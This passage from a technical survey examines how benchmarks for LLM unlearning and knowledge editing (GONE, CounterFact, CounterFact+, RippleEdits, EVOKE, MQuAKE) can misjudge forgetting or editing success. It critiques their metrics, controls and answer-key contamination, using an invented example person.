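Their main score is based on the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. They average these scores over each target's paths and then over targets. In the table, the first number in each cell is this score, and the second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

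| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Cut facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.96, 0.71 | 0.93, 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO + retain loss | 0.56, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO + retain loss | 0.39, 0.93 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.84 |

Removing every supporting fact could ruin the model. After gradient ascent on all of these facts, Gemma scored zero on a reasoning test but had a perfect path score, because a model that gets everything wrong has no intact paths. Removing only the minimum cut avoided most of this damage but broke fewer paths.

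The path score also averages over a target's supporting paths, although one intact path is enough to infer the target. If a target has ten paths and unlearning breaks nine, the score is at least 0.9 even though the target can still be inferred. The score does not measure whether the model would combine the facts on an intact path, because the evaluation tests each fact separately.

The search is incomplete. It found usable paths for 93 of the 100 targets on Gemma, and 1,376 paths in total, compared with 2,794 from a reference graph based on the novels. The average path score fell as the number of targets rose, from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. When Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on Qwen, NPO with a retain loss scored −0.05 even with the cut facts, which means that the model became more confident in the supporting facts.

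### Questions that run through the target

The GONE benchmark (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) makes the target fact one step in the chain of each multi-hop question. If the target is a film's director, a two-hop question may ask for the director's nationality, and a three-hop question for the capital of the director's country. GONE has 1,614 forget questions, 388 of them with two hops and 122 with three. The rest ask for the target directly, in other words or in reverse. Dahal and colleagues use only direct questions for unlearning.

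The facts come from Wikidata and ConceptNet. Wikidata supplies mostly definite relations, such as who directed a film, which suit multi-hop questions. ConceptNet supplies common-sense associations, such as what people use an object for. These often have several valid answers, so Dahal and colleagues leave them out of the multi-hop tests.

To limit overlap, each retain question is about the same subject as a target but a different type of relation, and its answer is more than three links away from the target's answer in the graph. The retain questions can therefore detect general damage to the model's knowledge of a subject, but they don't cover the linking facts that the chains depend on.

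Dahal and colleagues report one minus ROUGE-L recall, so higher scores mean more forgetting. Mistral-7B scored 0.582 on multi-hop questions before any unlearning, compared with 0.112 for Llama-3-8B. A high score for Mistral after unlearning therefore partly reflects questions that the original model already got wrong. To correct for this, the table shows how much of each model's original ROUGE score remained after unlearning.

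| Method | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, multi-hop | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| NPO | 39% | 67% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| NEDS | 0% | 0% | 0% | Under 1% |

After gradient ascent, Mistral could answer almost no direct questions but kept about half its multi-hop score. A test with only direct questions would have missed this. The remaining correct multi-hop answers could come from the target fact still stored in the model, but they could also be guesses, because most chains end in a country, a capital or a language.

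That possibility also makes the perfect scores for NEDS suspicious. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, combines NPO with ordinary training on neighbouring facts. A model that had never learned who directed a film would still sometimes guess the director's country correctly. The lack of any overlap therefore suggests that NEDS suppresses correct answers below the rate expected from a model that never learned the fact.

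Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. After NEDS, the average token probability Llama-3 assigned to correct multi-hop answers fell only from 0.882 to 0.753. A separate experiment on the same model reports 0.062 for direct questions and 0.223 for multi-hop questions. Whether those values measure forgetting or leakage, they conflict with the perfect scores in the main results. Dahal and colleagues take the absence of refusals after NEDS as evidence of real removal, but a model can also give wrong answers while retaining the knowledge.

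### Six types of reasoning

Most multi-hop tests use simple chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test six forms of reasoning, here with invented examples about Marlow:

| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain of facts | In which country is Edda Marlow's birthplace? |
| Modus ponens | Apply a rule to a case | Anyone born in Norway may enter a contest. May Marlow enter? |
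| Modus tollens | Reason back from a failed condition | Everyone who may enter a contest was born abroad. May Marlow, who lives in Norway, enter? |
| Leibniz's law | Use another name for the same person | Where was the cellist who performs as E. M. Lind born? |
| Conjunctive composition | Find what several things share | Which birthplace do Edda and Jonas Marlow have in common? |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Eliminate the alternatives | Marlow was born in Bergen, Oslo or Trondheim, but not in the last two. Where was she born? |

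The multi-hop questions combine facts from the Harry Potter novels and from MQuAKE, a set of questions for testing knowledge edits. GPT-4o wrote each question without naming the linking entity. One model then checked that each question broke down into the intended facts, and another checked that it had only one answer.

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They define forget quality as the proportional drop in accuracy after unlearning, which differs from TOFU's measure of the same name. With task vectors on Llama, forget quality was 59.0% on direct questions and 63.5% on simple chains, but 27.6% on modus tollens.

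Forget quality was higher on simple chains than on direct questions in eight of the 18 combinations of model and method and lower in ten, so simple chains did not consistently reveal more. With gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination questions were always among the two question types that appeared least forgotten.

Elimination questions may also be easier to guess, as the Marlow example shows. If the original model scores 80% on a set of questions and a model without the target would score 50%, perfect unlearning gives a forget quality of only 37.5%. Without the second score, an evaluator can't tell whether elimination exposed stored knowledge or made the question easier to guess.

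The researchers then applied three recovery tests, which change how the model runs or how an evaluator questions it without supplying the missing facts. The recovery rate, or the share of apparently forgotten answers that came back, was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in two. Some differences were large. In one test on Qwen3-32B, after unlearning with PALU, the rate was 18.5% for direct questions and 39.9% for multi-hop questions.

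Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses direct recall and leaves deeper connections intact. Another explanation is that multi-hop answers vary more between attempts. If a model failed some of these questions by chance, it would get some right on a second attempt even if the recovery procedure restored nothing. Repeating the original test without that procedure would measure this effect.

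### Why a chain can fail or succeed for other reasons

Suppose a model recalls the linking fact with probability p and the target with probability q. If the two are independent, and the model always combines the facts it recalls, then:

chain success = p × q

If the model recalls the link 80% of the time and the target 50% of the time, the chain succeeds 40% of the time. An evaluator might conclude that indirect questions expose the target less often than direct ones, although the model recalls the target equally often for both. If unlearning also halved recall of the link, chain success would fall to 20% with no further loss of the target.

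The two recalls may not be independent. For example, a method that reacts to Marlow's name could disrupt both at once. With the same recall rates of 80% and 50%, chain success can be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how often both recalls fail together.

Models also sometimes know both facts but fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studies these cases separately from cases where the model answers correctly. This failure matters for unlearning because some methods damage reasoning in general. In one of Qian and colleagues' settings, PALU halved Llama's score on a hard reasoning test, so failing a multi-hop question after PALU is weak evidence that the target fact is gone.

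Guessing has the opposite effect. If a model that cannot complete the chain still gives the right answer with probability g, then:

observed success = pq + (1 − pq)g

With p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and g = 0.25, this is 55%. The multi-hop question now seems to reveal more than the direct one, though the model's knowledge is the same. This could easily happen if the direct question asks for a town and the multi-hop question for a country.

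A shortcut is a more systematic guess, based on only part of the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) distinguishes answers a model associates with the subject from answers it associates with the wording of the relation. A model might answer "Norway" for Marlow because it associates her name with Norwegian music, without knowing her birthplace. A model that answered "Europe" whenever a question asked for someone's continent would be relying on the wording of the relation. The paper recommends excluding questions prone to either shortcut.

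### Controls for multi-hop probes

An evaluator can separate many of these causes by asking each hop alone, before and after unlearning. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", *Hopping Too Late* counts the correct answer, Yoko Ono, only if the model also completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. An unlearning evaluation would also have to test whether the model knows that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, since either link could break. The single-hop questions should use the same answer format as the full question.

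Evaluators can find shortcuts by removing the subject or the relation from a question and checking whether the model still gives the expected answer. They need to test both the original and the unlearned model, since unlearning may change which shortcuts work.

The best control is a model retrained without the forget corpus, which shows how often retained facts and guesses produce the right answer. When the facts are invented, as in EDU-RELAT, a copy fine-tuned without that corpus can serve as the control, and a model that never saw any of the facts would measure guessing alone. The table shows how to interpret the main combinations over a set of similar questions.

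| Direct question | Linking fact | Multi-hop question | Retrained model, multi-hop question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | The model still stores the target |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | The model stores the target but suppresses the direct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Retained facts or a shortcut are enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unlearning damaged the linking fact |
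| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | This test found no trace of the target |

If the unlearned model and a model retrained without the target fact both answer a multi-hop question correctly, the unlearned model's answer may have come from the retained facts or from the target fact still stored in it. The evaluator then needs another multi-hop question that includes the target fact as a step and whose answer the retained facts don't imply.

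### Should unlearning remove facts that others imply?

Wu and colleagues argue for removing enough supporting facts to block the inference, because an attacker who extracts those facts can work out the target fact. If Marlow wants nobody to learn her birthplace from the model, it matters little to her whether the answer is stored in the model or inferred from other facts.

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) defends the retrained model as the standard. It argues that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer a question from the retained data if the relevant information is also there. By this standard, a method that stops the model inferring Marlow's birthplace from Jonas's removes too much.

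*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals, which it calls untraining and unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples and is judged against a model retrained without them. If that retrained model can still predict the examples by generalising from others, the right solution can be to leave the original model almost unchanged. Unlearning removes a whole behaviour that the examples represent and is judged against a model that never trained on any example of that behaviour. Both goals are coherent, but one multi-hop score cannot measure success at both.

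*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) requires the model to be as uncertain about a fact as one trained without it, which leads to much the same answer as the retrained model. The paper also treats refusal as a sign of success, but this does not fit a fact that the remaining data implies. A model trained without Marlow's profile might still be almost certain that she was born in Bergen, in which case refusing would be wrong.

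*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) criticises the use of a retrained model as the reference because outsiders often cannot check it. It proposes instead that the model's outputs should reveal no information that the forget corpus adds to the retained data and prior knowledge. If Jonas's biography already implies Marlow's birthplace, the profile adds little about it, so there is little to remove.

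The main practical objection to deep unlearning is that it can remove many facts besides the target. Some targets in EDU-RELAT require the removal of more than ten facts, many of them from other people's biographies. To hide that Wyatt is Camila's child, a company might have to make the model forget who Wyatt's father is. Evaluations can also understate this loss. Wang and colleagues exclude all the supporting facts from their test of nearby knowledge, so losing the facts that DUMIC deliberately removes does not count as damage.

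It is also unclear where the removal should stop. Logical rules give a definite boundary, but much inference is only probable. If Marlow went to school in Bergen and her parents worked there, a model could make a good guess at her birthplace without any rule. Removing every fact that supports this guess would erase much of her family's history. Even then, a user who knew where Jonas was born could get the answer by including his birthplace in the prompt.

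## Knowledge editing: test questions too close to the edit, or too far from it

If an edit changes Edda Marlow's birthplace to Stavanger, an evaluator can ask the model where she was born and check for the new answer. Deciding what else to ask is harder. Questions very close to the edit can make it look more successful than it is, and the damage it did may not show up in answers to questions very far from it.

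### CounterFact's three scores

CounterFact, a benchmark that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, contains 21,919 false statements for editing methods to write into a model. Meng and colleagues chose false statements because earlier tests often asked for changes that the model already considered likely. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

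| Prompt | Subject | Relation | Right answer after the edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | Same | Same | English | Efficacy |
| Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | Same | Same, reworded | English | Paraphrase |
| The native language of Montesquieu is | Different | Same | French | Neighbourhood |

The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edits after which the model gives "English" a higher probability than "French". The paraphrase score (PS) applies the same comparison to reworded prompts, usually two per record. The neighbourhood score (NS) reverses it, since "French" should still win for other French speakers, and uses up to ten prompts. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

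S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The efficacy test is lenient because it compares only two answers. A model that gave "English" 2%, "French" 1% and "Italian" 60% would pass. Results for AlphaEdit, a method that tries to restrict its changes to directions that don't affect other knowledge, show how much the scoring can matter. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports an efficacy of 99.8% on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, reports 46.8% for the same method, model and dataset. (This is not the Singh who led *Unlearning That Lasts*.) That figure comes from an editing toolkit's own metric, which Singh treats as not comparable with scores based on relative probability. The difference in metrics probably explains part of the gap, though the settings may differ too.

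An older benchmark, zsRE, tests specificity by pairing each edit with an unrelated question. The table compares the two specificity tests on GPT-2 XL. ROME rewrites part of one layer, while KE and MEND each train a second network to produce the weight changes.

| Method | zsRE, unrelated question | CounterFact, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
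| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 23.4 | 70.3 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

Three of the five methods lost about half their neighbourhood score on CounterFact, although every method appeared harmless on zsRE. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, for example, models edited with KE and MEND also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. The zsRE questions did not detect this damage because they cover a very wide range of facts, while an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. *EngramEdit* (2026) still uses an unrelated question in its question-answering test.

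### CounterFact+: stating the edit first

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) suspected that this made the prompts too easy. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each prompt. For example, one prompt first states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then has the model complete a sentence about Montesquieu's native language. The correct answer is still French.

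The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, in per cent. The last two columns show the unedited model's score minus each edited model's score on the same prompts. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Loss from editing, CounterFact | Loss from editing, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | – | – |
| Limited fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 4 | 9 |
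| ROME | 79 | 33 | 4 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 1 | 23 |

The extra sentence alone lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The rest of the drop is damage from editing that CounterFact did not detect. Limited fine-tuning now looks best, but it may do less damage partly because its edits are weaker. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, its paraphrase score was 47.9, compared with 99.1 for ROME.

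Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to detect changes to words other than the old and new answers. When they moved the Louvre to Rome, for instance, mentioning the museum also made "Vatican" more likely. Their measure, neighbourhood KL divergence, covers every word w in the vocabulary:

NKL = sum over w of P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w))

P is the unedited model's distribution for the next word, and P* is the edited model's. Both models receive the same prompt, so the measure does not count the effect that the extra sentence has on the unedited model as damage. On GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, eleven times as high for MEMIT and 1.6 times as high for limited fine-tuning.

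The published divergences are too small to have come from the stated formula. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, yet the average gap in probability between the right and the edited answer moved by 0.23. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires a divergence of at least 0.026. The published values may have been divided by the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, which would not affect the comparison between methods.

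### Why ROME's side effects follow the subject

ROME treats a layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key k into a value Wk. It computes a key k* from the last token of the subject's name and finds a value v* that leads the model to the new answer. It then changes W so that k* produces v*. Rearranging Meng and colleagues' update rule gives the change in output for any other key k:

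change = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 when k equals k* and close to 0 when the two keys have little in common. Montesquieu's name produces a different key from Darrieux's, so CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test ROME where its edit has the least effect. Darrieux's name produces roughly the same key whether the question is about her language, her films or her birthplace.

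CounterFact does not measure accuracy on those other facts. It includes the prompt "Danielle Darrieux was born in", but scores the model's continuation for fluency and for its resemblance to texts about people who share the new property. A continuation that wrongly placed her birth in England could score well.

### RippleEdits: six tests of consequences

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested whether an edit changes the facts it should and leaves other facts about the same subject alone. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. In their running example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The scores are for LLaMA-7B after edits to facts about popular subjects. The in-context method leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before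 the question.

| Criterion | Example | ROME | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100 | 100 |
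| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. A relation-specificity score of 20.6 therefore means that ROME destroyed about four-fifths of the tested facts about the edited subjects. The score was 38.9 for random subjects and 59.3 for recently added facts. This damage had not shown up in the neighbourhood score. The low scores on the first three criteria also show that CounterFact's efficacy score overstates success, because it counts edits even if the model can't use them.

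In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after editing with ROME, only 20.5% were the original answer. Another 45% were evasions such as "unknown", and the rest were wrong names or unrelated text.

Because of the filtering, RippleEdits also doesn't measure how often a method's edits succeed. It has no paraphrases and no questions about unrelated subjects, so it complements CounterFact but can't replace it. The boundary between its criteria is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same, but they also describe a rule that siblings share a mother. Under that rule, the answer should change to Carminowe's mother.

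Singh tested newer methods on 100 RippleEdits edits and found the same gap between scores on the edit itself and scores on its consequences. On CounterFact, WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, scored 100 for efficacy, 85.5 for paraphrases and 100 for neighbours with Qwen2.5-7B. On RippleEdits, it got 5.1% of the consequences right, compared with 4.3% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit got 20.6% right, but it scored 9.3% on facts that should stay the same, compared with 37.2% for the unedited model. Retrieving the edit and putting it in the prompt scored 45.3% on consequences and 40.8% on unchanged facts. The comparison is not entirely even, because WISE accumulated edits in its memory during this test while the other methods started afresh each time.

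### EVOKE: the new answer in the wrong place

RippleEdits shows that edited models often give wrong answers about the edited subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that the wrong answer is often the one the edit inserted. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university Microsoft's founder attended. When GPT-J was edited with ROME, the average probability of the inserted answer on such multi-hop questions rose from 0.27% to 41%.

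They call this editing overfit and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it at several distances from the edit. Their main score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the edited one. They named it the Editing Overfit Score, although a higher value means less overfitting. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
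|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 53.1 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 80.4 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 33.8 |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 64.8 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 29.4 |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94.2 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 84.4 |

The first row is CounterFact's neighbourhood test, which again detects few problems with ROME. The second row keeps the subject and changes the relation, and ROME's score falls sharply, as expected from its update formula. The third row repeats the idea behind CounterFact+ and gives nearly the same figures for the unedited model and ROME. CounterFact therefore misses most of the overfitting in methods that locate a fact by its subject. It is better at detecting overfitting in MEND, which also overfits to the relation.

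ROME's edits also had some of their intended effect on the multi-hop questions, raising the average probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%. An evaluator who recorded only that increase would miss the much larger rise in the probability of the edited answer.

Optimising for the paraphrase score can make the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of each edit to MEMIT's training data, the paraphrase score improved but performance on every overfitting task declined. Adding other facts about the same subject improved performance on all of those tasks. Recent work still uses EVOKE, including *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). *FisherEdit* (2026) tests its method on CounterFact, RippleEdits and EVOKE, which together cover a wider range of distances from the edit than any one of them does.

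### Superficial editing: the old answer returns

In some contexts an edited model goes back to the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but answers Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before this prompt.

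They call such an edit superficial. They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit and ROME both had an efficacy of 100%. But the old answer came back in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 55.0% after ROME when the prompt began with the Wikipedia summary, and in 34.5% and 38.4% when it began with the question. CounterFact's efficacy and paraphrase prompts don't contain the old answer, so scores on them overstate how reliably the new answer has replaced it.

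These percentages are not general failure rates, because Xie and colleagues selected cases that already showed the fault. Their prefixes also contain the answer that they count as a failure, and CounterFact+ showed that even an unedited model is more likely to output words that appear in its prompt. A useful control would be a prefix with a name that was never the answer, such as Angela Merkel. If the edited model answered "Merkel" after that prefix as often as it answers "Biden" after the original one, the prompt would explain the result better than the idea that the model still stores the old answer.

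Xie and colleagues present evidence that certain later-layer attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) brought the old answer back, and intervening on these heads affected the result. ROME and similar methods change a different part of the network, so the old association could survive in those heads. But a head that copied the name from the prefix might produce some of the same pattern.

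### Several edits to one subject

A real correction may cover several facts about one subject. If the magazine got both Marlow's birthplace and her teacher wrong, the company has to edit the same subject twice. CounterFact rarely tests this because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built S2RKE, a dataset that averages 4.9 records per subject.

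In a preliminary test, they used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Efficacy and paraphrase scores fell as the number per subject rose, but the neighbourhood score didn't change. They then tested sequences in which the first and last edits had either the same subject or different subjects. The first edit did much worse when the subject was the same, so the last edit had interfered with it.

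The way ROME's lookup table works may explain this. Two edits to Marlow use almost the same key, and Duan and colleagues measured a similarity close to 1 between such keys in MEMIT. The second edit assigns a new value to that key, so the first edit survives only to the extent that the new value preserves it. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, all suffered from this interference. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method based on individual neurons did not, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

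A benchmark with one edit per subject makes editing look more successful than it is, because it leaves out cases in which edits overwrite each other. Testing each edit immediately after making it would also hide overwriting by later edits. *FisherEdit* avoids this second problem by processing all the edits before testing each one on the final model.

### Tests in which the edit always applies

Some methods store edits outside the model and decide, for each question, whether any apply. Suppose such a system has stored an edit that changes Marlow's birthplace to Stavanger, and every test question rewords "Where was Marlow born?" A system that answered "Stavanger" to every question, whatever it asked, would get full marks.

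Singh measured this problem with a system called INLAY, which stores edits in a table and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each question, it can recite a stored edit, reason from retrieved text, or abstain and let the model answer from its own knowledge. He ran all the available actions on 1,689 questions from three datasets, including CounterFact. A selector that always chose the best action scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that recited the edit wherever possible and otherwise reasoned from the text. Abstaining worked on 19 questions, but another action also worked on each of them.

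The cause is that all of these questions expect the edited answer. Singh then removed the relevant edit from the table for about half the questions, so that the system should not have applied any edit to them. Abstaining became the only action that succeeded on 52 questions, and the perfect selector beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. This confirms the cause, but deleting an edit is an artificial way to create such cases, and real questions outside an edit's scope might give a larger or smaller difference.

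His claim that the result is a fault of the benchmarks is too strong for CounterFact, which includes neighbourhood prompts, questions to which the edit does not apply. His own appendix reports scores on these prompts, including 82.6 for INLAY on GPT-J, so they do penalise a system for applying edits too widely. The problem arises when an evaluator leaves those questions out or reports them separately from the score used to compare methods. That score then doesn't reflect the damage from unnecessary edits or give a system credit for avoiding them.

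### What carries over to unlearning

These lessons about distance largely apply to unlearning too. The unrelated questions in zsRE have the same weakness as distant retain questions, and CounterFact+ works much like BLUR's combined prompts. A test in which every edit applies is like an unlearning test with no retain questions. Xie and colleagues also found similar attention-head patterns in models that had only superficially unlearned a fact.

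The efficacy score can't be used for unlearning, because it measures whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and unlearning supplies no new answer. If an edited model answers "Stavanger", that is evidence that the edit worked, whereas a model may fail to answer "Bergen" for several reasons.

EVOKE's measure of overfitting applies to only some unlearning methods. If a model is trained to say "I don't know", an evaluator can check whether it also gives that answer to questions about other people. Gradient ascent doesn't train the model to give a particular answer, so there is no phrase to check for. The divergence measure from CounterFact+ is more useful there because it needs no list of expected answers. However, the retrained model would be a better reference than the original one wherever forgetting should change the answer.

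In tests of consequences, other facts about Prince should also survive both an edit and the removal of a single fact. But a question that depends on the targeted fact usually has a new correct answer after an edit, while after a removal the right response depends on what the retained facts still imply.

An edit is also a poor substitute for removal. The efficacy score can reach 100% while some prompts still produce the old answer, so replacing Bergen with Stavanger would not show that Marlow's original birthplace had been removed. Singh suggests that external tables could help with legal requests for deletion, because removing a row removes the edit completely. That works for facts that were added as edits, but if the model learned Marlow's birthplace from the magazine profile, the fact is in the weights, and deleting the row that says "Stavanger" would bring "Bergen" back.

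## Knowledge editing: edits that change the answers to other test questions

If an edit changes Edda Marlow's birthplace from Bergen to Stavanger, the answers to other test questions may change too. "Who is the mayor of the town where Marlow was born?" needs a new answer, but "In which country was Marlow born?" does not, because both towns are in Norway. An evaluator who applies many edits at once has to trace these effects through the whole test set, or the answer key will be wrong for some questions. MQuAKE, a popular multi-hop benchmark for knowledge editing, had many such errors in its answer key.

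### How MQuAKE works

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, tested whether a model that can repeat an edited fact can also use it. From a part of Wikidata with 37 relations and the most commonly linked 20% of entities, they sampled chains of two, three or four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. For each remaining chain, ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question that names only the first entity and asks for the last.

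To make the edits, they replaced the objects of one or more facts with random alternatives of the same type and followed the new walk to its end. They kept a case only if the final answer changed. One case asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

| Link | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edit) |
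| Employer of that person | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Headquarters of that employer | Emeryville | Beijing (edit) |

Watt's employer is not an edit, so the model has to supply that fact itself.

The full counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 cases, but most researchers use a subset of 3,000 called MQuAKE-CF-3K. Another set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases, each with one real change, such as a new British prime minister. These changes come from comparing Wikidata in April 2021 with Wikidata in April 2023. A model gets a case right if it correctly answers at least one of the three versions of the question.

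When Zhong, Wu and colleagues edited one case at a time, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the facts edited with MEMIT but answered 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had given the original answers to 40.5% of them. They also tested batches of up to 3,000 cases, applying all the edits in a batch before asking the questions.

The paper's own method, MeLLo, stores each edit as a sentence and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model splits a question into steps and answers each one. At every step, MeLLo retrieves the most similar stored sentence, and the model checks whether it contradicts the answer. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo's accuracy fell from 52.1% when it stored the edits for one case at a time to 30.9% when it stored the edits for 3,000 cases together. Accuracy fell partly because the right edits became harder to find. MeLLo retrieved all the relevant edits in 88.1%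 of cases when it stored one case at a time, but in only 59.7% when it stored 3,000.

### One case's edit, another case's answer

Each answer in MQuAKE assumes that only that case's own edits apply. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, checked what happens when this is false. (They are "the auditors" below, because the two papers have different first authors named Zhong.)

In their main example, case 482 asks for the capital of the country where the actor Kamal Haasan holds citizenship, and its edit makes him a citizen of the United States. Case 126 asks for the continent of the same country. Suppose an evaluator edits case 482 and leaves case 126 unedited:

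| Link in case 126 | Original fact | With case 482's edit | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haasan's country of citizenship | India | United States | India |
| Continent of that country | Asia | North America | Asia |

The faulty answer key rewards weaker editing, because a method that fails to find the edit answers "Asia" and is marked correct, while a method that applies the edit consistently answers "North America" and is marked wrong.

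One case's edit can also change the answer to another edited case. Case 1570 asks who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, so the answer becomes J. R. R. Tolkien. Case 1968 asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. Its edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the answer key lists Shakespeare. When both edits are applied, the chain of facts runs from Housemarque to Helsinki to Black Speech to Tolkien, and the listed answer is wrong. Case 1570's answer stays correct because its chain no longer passes through Finnish.

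The auditors call both problems contamination. They drew random samples of cases from MQuAKE-CF-3K to edit and counted how many other cases the edits affected. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| Cases edited | Unedited cases affected | Edited cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2,999 | 0 of 1 |
| 100 | 2,013 of 2,900 (69%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 of 2,000 (89%) | 265 of 1,000 (27%) |
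| 2,000 | 910 of 1,000 (91%) | 619 of 2,000 (31%) |
| 3,000 | None left | 998 of 3,000 (33%) |

As the number of edits increases, fewer unedited cases are affected, but only because fewer unedited cases remain. The share of remaining unedited cases that are affected rises, since more edits can affect each one. Among edited cases, both the number and the share affected rise.

The 100 cases contain only about 150 different edits, but they can affect 2,013 other cases. This is probably because the walks use few relations and common entities, and facts about countries come near the end, so many walks end on the same facts. For example, an edit to the capital of the United States could affect many of them.

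In MQuAKE-T, editing 100 cases affects 1,421 of the 1,868 cases in the dataset. Editing all the cases affects only one, presumably because the changes come from a single later version of Wikidata and are therefore consistent.

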